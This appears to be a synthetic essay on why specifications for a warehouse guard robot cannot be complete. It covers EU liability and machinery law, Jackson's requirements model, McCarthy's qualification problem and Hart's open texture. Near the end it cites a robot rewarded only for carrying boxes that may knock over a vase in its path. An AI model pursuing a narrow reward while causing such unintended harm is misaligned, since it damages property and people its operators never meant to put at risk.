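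Most of the guard robot's semantic failures would be ordinary defects in this sense. If a written program lacks a rule about people in the street, an engineer can identify the gap and show that a few lines of code would have closed it. Vladeck's special category fits better when a vision-language-action model controls the robot, because the model's assumptions are spread over millions of numbers and there may be no specific line at fault. As more robots use such models, failures of this kind could become the most common.

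Vladeck would also let courts hold all the companies that helped build the machine jointly liable, since the part that failed may come from a supplier. Smart and colleagues find the case for strict liability compelling in some contexts and present their own theory as an addition to it. They think courts, lawmakers and industry may accept fault more readily if there is a clear way to identify it.

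The two approaches can work together. Strict liability can ensure that the injured person is compensated, and the four duties can then help the developer and the procurer divide the cost.

*Just Strict Liability*, a later law review article, goes further than Vladeck. It argues that letting a machine make a judgement about people fails those people, even when doing so is reasonable, and that whoever does it should pay for the harm. On that view, the warehouse owner might owe compensation to a pedestrian whom the robot hurt, simply because the owner replaced a guard's judgement with software.

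### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December, which some guides still give. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Robots already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

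Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A robot that follows its program exactly may not seem to have malfunctioned, but the court must still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

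Two of the available defences matter for semantic failures. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would probably fail for a robot that goes out to question pedestrians, because Smart and colleagues described the problem in print in 2021. The maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. If the security firm told the developer to make the robot ignore everyone outside the window, and the robot then ignored a man who climbed in and attacked a worker, a written record of that instruction would help the developer prove this defence.

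The directive does not cover free software that people develop or supply outside a business. A firm that builds such software into its robot is still liable for the defects the software introduces, which could include an overlooked default setting.

The directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A pedestrian whom the robot runs into could claim. A company whose robot missed a burglar could not recover the value of the stolen stock this way and would have to rely on its contract with the security firm. An employee whom the robot questioned all night would usually receive no compensation.

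A second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), on machinery, concerns how companies build the robot. It applies from 20 January 2027, though a European Parliament summary gives 14 January, the date before a correction changed it. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for the police or the military, but it would normally cover a private warehouse robot.

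The control system of an autonomous machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Somebody has to define both, so the boundary on the guard robot's map is a legal matter as well as a technical one. If the robot leaves its defined space and injures a pedestrian, it has probably broken a mandatory safety rule under one law, and a court would then presume under the other that it was defective. The presumption wouldn't help the pedestrian if the firm had carelessly drawn the boundary to include the pavement.

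The regulation also sets out a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, the machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. A human guard can therefore intervene, but only after the robot has sent an alert or the guard has noticed a problem.

Manufacturers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use not intended in the instructions but resulting from readily predictable human behaviour. They must first remove the danger through design, then add protection against what remains, and only then warn users about the rest. A firm that knows its robot may drive into people on the pavement therefore can't just warn about this in the manual if it could have kept the robot indoors. The instructions must describe the machine's intended use and the precautions it needs,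 and may be digital as long as customers can ask for paper.

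## Why the list of assumptions cannot be completed

A specification can cover only what its writers have thought of. Smart and colleagues conclude that semantic failures are "inevitable", however hard developers try to avoid them. They give most of their reasons when they discuss how robots recognise objects. People use background knowledge to tell a shirt from an apple, and Smart and colleagues think nobody could encode it all, because there is too much of it, parts of it conflict, and people struggle to put it into words. For example, apples are small, but a hot-air balloon in the shape of an apple is still an apple in a way.

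That argument is short for such a strong claim, but software engineering, logic, legal philosophy and economics offer fuller ones, which point to four separate causes. A rule may depend on a fact that nobody stated, it may have more exceptions than anyone can list, its words may have no precise boundaries, or its author may have expected people to apply it with discretion. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

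### Facts that a rule depends on

Even a clear rule needs facts about the world before it has the right effect. Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, worked out the relationship in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes it as:

E, S ⊢ R

- R is the requirement, which is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- S is the specification, which covers only things the machine can sense or control.
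- E is what is true of the surroundings whatever the machine does.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S together. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

One of Jackson's examples is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off, so if the software switches it off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car coasted for 10 inches instead, passengers would face a step of 1.75 inches, even though the software had done what its specification required.

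"Do not leave the building" works in the same way. The guard robot can't sense the building as such. It can only compare its estimated position with a map. Suppose that walls keep it in everywhere except at the doorways:

- R: no part of the robot ever goes outside the building.
- S: the software cuts the motors as soon as it estimates that the robot's centre is 1.25 metres from a doorway on the map.

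R follows only with the help of some assumptions about the surroundings and the robot's body.

| Assumption in E | Distance to allow | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows every opening the robot fits through | – | A contractor takes out a wall panel |
| The position estimate is off by at most 30 cm | 0.30 m | The wheels skid |
| The robot stops within 55 cm | 0.55 m | The floor is wet |
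| No part of the robot is more than 40 cm from its centre | 0.40 m | Somebody fits a longer bumper |
| Nobody moves the robot | – | A worker pushes it into the yard to clear the way |

The three distances add up to 1.25 metres. If any of the five assumptions is false, the robot may end up outside even if its software works perfectly. The owner's order therefore depends on at least five facts that the owner didn't mention.

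*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), lists three possible repairs when engineers can't show that R follows: strengthening the specification, strengthening the assumptions or weakening the requirement. For the guard robot, these could mean braking earlier, building a raised sill across each doorway, or accepting that the bumper may poke out of the door.

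A valid deduction doesn't show that its assumptions are true. Godfrey and colleagues describe an aeroplane that overshot a runway because its software blocked reverse thrust. The developers had assumed that a plane's wheels turn whenever it moves along a runway. This runway was wet, and the wheels slid over the water without turning, so the software did not detect that the plane was moving on the ground. A computer could have checked every step from the assumptions to the requirement and found no mistake.

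A display can hide the same kind of assumption. Jackson explains that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Likewise, if a guard robot's screen shows "inside the building", it shows only the robot's estimate of its position.

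Some of the missing facts are well known, but not to the people who build the machine. In February 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help her. Smart and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have considered this case, because sleeping on a floor mat is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. The title of *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) refers to this kind of tacit knowledge, which a customer has but the engineers may never hear about. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, a 2025 survey of the field, reports that checking whether requirements are complete still depends heavily on knowing the setting.

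Lift engineers know what to measure, such as how far the car coasts. But nobody has a full list of the facts a human guard uses, so the "semantic gap" that Burton and colleagues describe remains.

### Exceptions that never run out

An engineer who tries to find the missing facts one by one may never finish. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained why around 1980 in *Circumscription*, where he called this the qualification problem. However many conditions a program includes, somebody can always think of another. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, you need oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other.

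McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to a man who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, the man replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

These conditions concern whether an action will work, but the guard robot also needs to know whether it should act at all. Suppose the owner tells it to ask everyone without clearance for a pass. It should probably not interrupt someone who is up a ladder, giving first aid or on the phone to the fire brigade, and most readers could easily add more exceptions.

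Exceptions can also combine. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the person is on a ladder and whether an alarm is sounding, have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. Staging them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years, and each additional circumstance would double the time.

That figure overstates the work, because a programmer rarely needs a separate rule for every combination. If each circumstance has the same effect whatever the others are, twenty rules are enough. Eight well-chosen tests can include every combination of any two of the twenty circumstances, such as the worker who has a valid pass and is lying on the floor, if both circumstances are on the list. But no choice of tests helps with a circumstance that nobody has thought of.

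McCarthy's remedy is to stop listing conditions and reason by default. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that nothing does unless its facts imply otherwise. A rule for the guard robot could take this form:

(person in view ∧ ¬cleared ∧ ¬prevented) → ask

Engineers can leave the rule unchanged and later add the fact that being on a ladder prevents questioning. The new fact cancels a conclusion the robot would otherwise have drawn. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding statements to a set never invalidates a conclusion that already followed from it.

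Defaults let the robot act without a complete list, but it can also act wrongly. McCarthy says a conclusion reached this way is correct only if the program has considered all the relevant facts. A robot with no facts about ladders will conclude that nothing is wrong and call up to a person at the top of a ladder. In a river-crossing puzzle, everyone accepts that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle and common sense imply, but McCarthy treats the same assumption as a guess when the river is real.

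He also doubted that probabilities would solve the problem. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

### Words without a sharp edge

A robot could have every relevant fact and still be unable to determine whether it has left a building. Suppose a lorry has backed up to the loading bay with its rear doors open, and the warehouse floor continues level into the trailer. If the robot drives in, its location is clear, but it is unclear whether the word "building" covers the trailer.

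The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this kind of uncertainty "open texture". In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car.

Hart argues that lawmakers can't settle all such cases in advance because they can't foresee every combination of circumstances and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. They have decided that quiet matters more than the use of motor cars, but not whether it matters more than children's use of toys. The warehouse owner may likewise never have considered whether the robot should check trailers, in which case the programmer has no intention to discover.

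The owner can end the doubt by drawing the boundary across the bay door. Hart objects that fixing a word's meaning like this decides future cases "in the dark", including some that the owner would have wanted to treat differently.

Numbers have the same drawback. Suppose the owner defines loitering as standing near the gate for longer than a set time, and five people stop there one night. A lost visitor stays for 3 minutes, a burglars' lookout for 4, an employee on a cigarette break for 6, a burglar for 15, and a driver waiting to unload for 25.

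| Time limit | Innocent people reported | Criminals missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 2 |

Every possible time limit misjudges at least two of the five people, because the owner cares why people are standing there and the robot measures only how long. A limit can misjudge cases even when the robot measures the right thing. If "after hours" starts at 18:00, the robot treats someone who arrives at 17:59 differently from someone who arrives at 18:01, though the owner would see no difference.

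The law professor Lon Fuller went further than Hart. He asked whether the ban on vehicles would stop a group from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it isn't obvious that the rule should exclude it. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking the idea that words alone determine even the clear cases. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

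A guard robot told to "question anyone you see" might meet a firefighter in the warehouse at night. The instruction plainly covers firefighters, but no sensible owner would want the robot to stop one and ask for a pass. Defining "anyone" more precisely wouldn't help, because its meaning is already clear.

Vague rules can still be written as code. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart was mainly advocating a policy of applying rules in a way that leaves room for discretion. On that reading, the owner can always replace a vague word with a precise one, but has to choose between the mistakes caused by a rigid rule and those made by whoever would otherwise use judgement.

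### Rules that count on discretion

Some rules contain no vague words and still produce bad results when a machine applies them exactly. Hartzog and colleagues argue that certain laws rest on "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". Police have limited time and concentrate on the offences that matter most, so exact enforcement makes a law much harsher, as the speed-limit experiment showed.

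Some automated systems build in a little leniency as a number. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to Hartzog and colleagues. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 to 2.7 metres in that time.

Some assumptions can't be replaced by a number. Suppose the warehouse requires everyone on site after hours to carry a pass. The owner may still expect a human guard to let off a manager who has come back for some keys and left the pass in the car. If the owner writes that exception into the rules, any burglar can use the same excuse. The leniency works only because a person judges each story and nobody can count on being let off.

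Hartzog and colleagues therefore want to keep some human inefficiency in the system. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that an agency that automates one of these should preserve human judgement in another. For example, the guard robot could find people and check their passes, and a human guard could decide what happens to someone without a pass.

Employers face a similar problem when they hire people. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation, which is true of nearly all contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this idea to AI, comparing a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a human worker doing the same job. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention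 vases. Social norms, and courts if necessary, supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for the boxes may knock the vase over if it stands on the quickest route.

Courts can make a security firm pay for damage its robot causes, but the threat of a lawsuit changes the robot's behavior only if somebody at the firm updates its software. A human guard can take that threat into account even in a situation that nobody at the firm has considered.

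### How far the replies go

Given these arguments, every list of assumptions for a job like guarding is very likely incomplete, but that doesn't mean the robot will fail often. A missing exception does harm only when the situation it covers occurs and the robot then does the wrong thing. Developers can also reduce the risk by making the robot do less, but then it guards less, and Smart and colleagues point out that tighter control makes a robot less useful elsewhere.

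One reply is that some rules are definite enough to code. Escher and colleagues summarise law professor Harry Surden's "variable determinacy thesis", which holds that software can model areas of law where officials have little freedom to reach different results, such as personal income tax. Hart similarly argues that rules work best where one easily recognised feature, such as killing, nearly always outweighs everything else, so that the exceptions are few and simple to state. "Never drive into the yard" is close to this kind of rule, unlike "Question anyone suspicious".

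Definite rules deal with vague words and reduce the need for discretion, but they don't supply missing facts, as the five assumptions behind "do not leave the building" show. They also don't guarantee correct code, since most of the bankruptcy tools in Escher and colleagues' experiment were wrong about the settled part of the law. Those mistakes were avoidable, so they are evidence that translation is difficult but don't show that failure is inevitable.

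A closed warehouse also has fewer surprises than a street. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, attribute part of the uncertainty about the safety of self-driving cars to the open setting where they operate. A warehouse owner can make assumptions true, for example by locking the doors, drying the floor and banning lorries from the bay overnight. If the owner fixes 12 of the 20 circumstances in this way, the number of combinations falls from over a million to 256.

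Fixing the surroundings is probably the best answer to missing facts and endless exceptions, and it can also remove some unclear cases, such as the trailer. But some people who enter the building will still be ill, have forgotten their passes or have an emergency, and fixing the surroundings doesn't determine when the robot should be lenient with them.

Learned models weaken part of Smart and colleagues' argument. In 2021 they wrote that encoding all the necessary background knowledge was impossible, assuming that somebody would have to encode it. A language model learns much of this knowledge from text. It can also apply a rule according to its purpose, so a strong model would probably let the firefighter through. This helps with common facts, familiar exceptions and many unclear words.

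A model's general knowledge doesn't include the facts of the site, such as which doors the map omits. It also can't supply a decision that the owner hasn't made. A model may give a sensible answer about the trailer, but that answer comes from the model, not the owner. Similarly, information about how guards usually treat a forgotten pass doesn't authorize the robot to excuse one.

Godfrey and colleagues note that when a system uses a learned model, S is informal too, so engineers can no longer deduce R from precise statements and have to measure how often the system behaves correctly. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) think that a combination of new methods may partly close the resulting gaps in safety assurance.

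The last reply is that a nonzero failure rate can be acceptable. Jackson accepts that no rule for recognising things in the world is perfect, and asks only that a rule be good enough for its setting during the system's working life. "It is a bird" may be good enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. Godfrey and colleagues recommend weighing the probability and cost of each assumption's failure. If workers push the robot into the yard twice a year and fetching it costs $40 each time, the owner loses $80 a year and can ignore the problem. If the robot slides out on a wet floor once every five years and is wrecked by a lorry, costing $30,000, the average loss is $6,000 a year, and a $1,000 sill is well worth buying.

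This reply applies to all four causes, because it accepts some failures from each. But the owner can do the calculation only for assumptions already on the list. Counting all failures in operation also captures those caused by unlisted assumptions, but it misses failures too rare to have happened yet, which may be the most serious. Other people also have a say in what is acceptable, including pedestrians the robot might knock down, who never agreed to the failure rate.

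Legislatures handle cases they can't foresee by leaving some decisions until later. Hart describes laws that set a general standard, such as a safe system of work, and let a specialist body write the detailed rules. A warehouse owner could similarly fix the boundary and the stopping distance, have the robot call the human guard about any case its rules don't cover, and turn the guard's decisions into new rules every week. This works only when the robot can detect that a case is new. If its map shows the trailer as more warehouse floor, it will drive in without calling anyone.
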